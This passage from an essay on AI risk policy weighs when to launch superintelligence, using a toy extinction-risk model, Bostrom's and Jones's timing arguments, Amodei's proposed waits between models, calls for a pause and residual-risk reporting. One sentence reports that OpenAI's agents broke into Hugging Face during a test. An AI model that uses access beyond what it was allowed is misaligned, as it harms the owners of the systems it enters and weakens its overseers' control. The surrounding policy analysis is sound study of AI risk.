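But if the rival uses the same research, its launch is no more dangerous than one's own launch on the same day, so the fear of coming second gives no reason to hurry. The best wait goes back to 15 years, and with a 5% yearly chance of a rival launch, the total risk is 3.2%. This is a good reason to share safety research, although sharing could also backfire. A government that fears a nuclear war might put the yearly risk of waiting at 1% instead of 0.1%, and in this model it would launch once the risk from launching fell below about 5%. Research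 that reduced that risk to 4% might therefore cause a launch that was still far too early for everyone else.

The model also assumes that people know how much safer the system has become. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory behind the research is wrong, in which case the risk is still 10%. After 15 years, the real risk of launching is then about 1.4% instead of 0.5%, and the total is 2.9%. The best launch date hardly changes, because waiting longer doesn't help if the theory is wrong. The researchers would do better to spend some of those years testing the theory.

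Nobody knows the yearly risk of waiting either. Bostrom judged in *Superintelligence* that it was low compared with the risk from AI. In *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group discussion of the book, Kenzi Amodei objected, citing the "Great Filter", the idea that something stops nearly all life from becoming a civilisation visible from space. That idea gives some reason to worry about dangers that come before AI, but it is weak evidence about any particular century because the obstacle may lie far in our past.

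### The cost of delay

For people who count future generations fully, a small reduction in the risk of extinction can justify a long delay in settling the universe. Each year of delay loses an enormous number of possible lives, because the universe's matter and energy could support so many people. But Bostrom (2003) points out in *Astronomical Waste* that galaxies last for billions of years. If the future could last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses about 1% of it, and a 1% chance of extinction loses the same share in expectation. He concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

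Bostrom also saw that people who care only about those alive now, or certain to live later, should give speed more weight, since anyone who dies during the delay misses the benefits. His 2026 paper develops that idea. The invented model above included only extinction as a harm of waiting. Bostrom also counts ordinary deaths, and his assumption of 40 remaining years of life implies that 2.5% of people die each year. With the same 10% starting risk and the same pace of research, the best choice under his formula is to launch at once. If each future year is valued 3% less than the one before, the best choice is to wait only about three months.

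So the choice between launching now and waiting 15 years depends mostly on whose deaths count. But Bostrom's simplification also exaggerates the harm of a short delay. By his own figure, about 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 0.76% of the world's population a year. Most people alive are far from old age, so their deaths will come later than a constant rate of 2.5% implies. With the actual death rate, the best delay in the same example is about five years.

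Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, rather than to Russian roulette. The comparison is fair in that doing nothing is also risky, but a patient consents to surgery, and a failed operation doesn't kill other patients. Bostrom himself says the best launch date differs between people. Someone old or very ill has more reason to favour an early launch than a healthy young person.

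In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that society shouldn't base its decisions on the interests of existing people. The reply was that voters and governments usually take an even narrower view, since they care relatively little about people in other countries. That doesn't justify the narrower view, though it may describe politics accurately. A better point, from another exchange about the paper, is that existing people want things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as for the world not to end.

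Economists have studied a similar trade-off. In a 2024 model by Charles Jones, which Bostrom summarises, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more.

Suppose, for example, that people value a year of life at six times a year's consumption. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to their welfare, they should accept up to a 28% risk of extinction to become ten times richer. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the limit is 13%, and even unlimited wealth wouldn't justify more than about 14%. Jones found that the tolerable risk rises greatly if AI also reduces deaths from other causes, because longer lives are worth more than greater wealth in such calculations.

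Growth can also affect how much people spend on safety. Jones argued in 2016 that richer societies value safety more, which can make it right to slow growth or to direct research towards saving lives. Leopold Aschenbrenner used the same idea in 2020 to argue for faster growth, because it could shorten the period in which people can build weapons that might end civilisation but aren't yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. His argument supports growth in general better than it supports rushing the technology that creates the danger.

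### Proposals to slow AI in 2026

The most ambitious proposal comes from Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom notes that their treaty would have no end date, although they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. In the hypothetical model, a starting risk of 99% would justify waiting about 26 years if research cut the risk by a fifth each year, and about 150 years if it cut the risk by 2% each year. Much of their disagreement with AI companies is therefore about how dangerous the systems are now and how quickly research can make them safer.

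Amodei proposed a much shorter delay. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. The Indian Express reports that he worried about AI systems helping to build their successors, and about misaligned agents causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months. He asked companies to admit permanent outside evaluators, democracies to coordinate safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments to seek wider agreements.

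His second essay, in November, made the plan more specific. According to Mynavi News, he wants laws that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and let regulators extend the wait. The laws would also let authorities stop training or release if a model's safeguards didn't match its abilities. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security work. It has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others.

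In the invented model, waiting 90 days lowers the risk of launching from 10% to about 9.5%. That reduction is around 20 times the risk added by waiting, but most of the danger remains. Waiting two years would lower the risk of launching to 6.7%. To halve it in two years, researchers would have to cut it by about 29% a year, so Amodei's hopes depend on unusually fast progress.

Bostrom argues that researchers would learn most quickly once they could study the finished system, so he favours reaching the capability fast and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The wait between models that Amodei proposes would use time in a similar way.

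The weakness of this plan is that a dangerous system may do harm before anyone deploys it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, at a stage when Bostrom's plan would have researchers safely studying the system. Researchers may also learn less from tests than they hope. In one of Bostrom's models, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its underlying risk. Five passes in a row then raise the odds that the risk is 10% rather than 20% by a factor of only 1.8, so such tests can reveal a terrible system but can't rule out a fairly dangerous one.

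Amodei calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian countries might get ahead. He doesn't want American companies to slow down alone if Chinese ones are free to continue, and he expects a worldwide pause to be very hard to verify. He supports restrictions on advanced chips, and thinks a wider American lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate limits. The model supports part of this, since cutting the yearly chance of a reckless rival launch from 20% to 5% makes it worth waiting about four more years. But a lead makes people safer only if the leader uses it to wait.

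Mowshowitz thinks the worry about China is manageable. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined. The question is useful because it separates the belief that others would cheat from the belief that AI is worth the risk anyway. Mowshowitz supports Amodei's call for compulsory risk reports, but he doubts that anyone could write rules that an unwilling company couldn't evade.

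Pauses can also cause problems besides lost benefits. Bostrom lists many, including research moving to less careful countries, military exemptions, and a sudden jump in ability after the pause because chips improved during it. He thinks fewer of these dangers arise when a leading company uses its lead to work on safety than when a government imposes a ban, but companies' leads last only a few months.

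British regulators already account for danger that a precaution moves elsewhere. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* gives the example of a company that stores a hazardous substance in drums instead of one large tank. The neighbours are safer, but the workers who change the drums face more risk, and the company has to subtract this from the benefit. People who propose a pause should likewise subtract the risk from research that would move abroad. Those who oppose one should count the risk of continuing, because a list of ways a pause could fail doesn't show that continuing is safer.

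### How to state the risk that remains

Decisions about waiting need a numerical estimate of the risk, even a rough one. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed the frameworks of five AI companies in 2025. None stated how much residual risk the company would accept or included a plan to estimate that risk in numbers. The companies have since changed their frameworks, but it still makes sense to ask, as Collman and his co-authors do, for estimates that include dangers nobody has identified and for a level of risk at which work would stop. They argue that a main reason to publish such estimates is to let critics correct them.

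Readers also need to know whether a number is an estimate or, like the collider figures, an upper limit that depends on its assumptions. The Open University notes that this distinction is hard to communicate with one-in-a-million figures, which are upper limits.

After 15 years of research, the developers in the invented model could state their risk like this: "We estimate a 0.5% chance that launching this system will cause human extinction, if our measurements of progress are correct. We think there is a 10% chance that they are wrong and that the risk is still 10%, so our overall estimate is 1.4%. This covers the launch itself and assumes that nobody changes the system afterwards." They should also say what would change their minds. If an independent team found that the measurements were as likely to be wrong as right, the estimate would rise to about 5%. Before they see that result, the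 developers should decide whether they would still launch.
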